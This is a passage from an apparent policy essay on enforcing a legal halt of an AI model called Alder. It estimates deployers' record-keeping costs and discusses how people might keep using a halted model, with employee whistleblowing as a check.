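Keeping records would cost money even for deployers that did nothing wrong. If each of the 5,000 deployers spent ten hours on the halt at $100 an hour, it would cost them $1,000 each, or $5 million in total, before any lost business. A $1,000 cost is modest for a bank but annoying for a shop that used Alder to write product descriptions. The law could let small users of a hosted model send a one-line confirmation instead, since the developer or cloud host would already have cut them off.

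Evasion is the hardest problem. Someone can rename a downloaded model, retrain it a little and keep using it on a private machine, and these measures would not reliably detect this. But a business that depends on the model usually needs several employees to keep it running, and any of them can report the violation. In aviation, an anonymous call exposed American Air Network's missed AD. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but not the employees of a bank or a hospital that keeps using a halted model.
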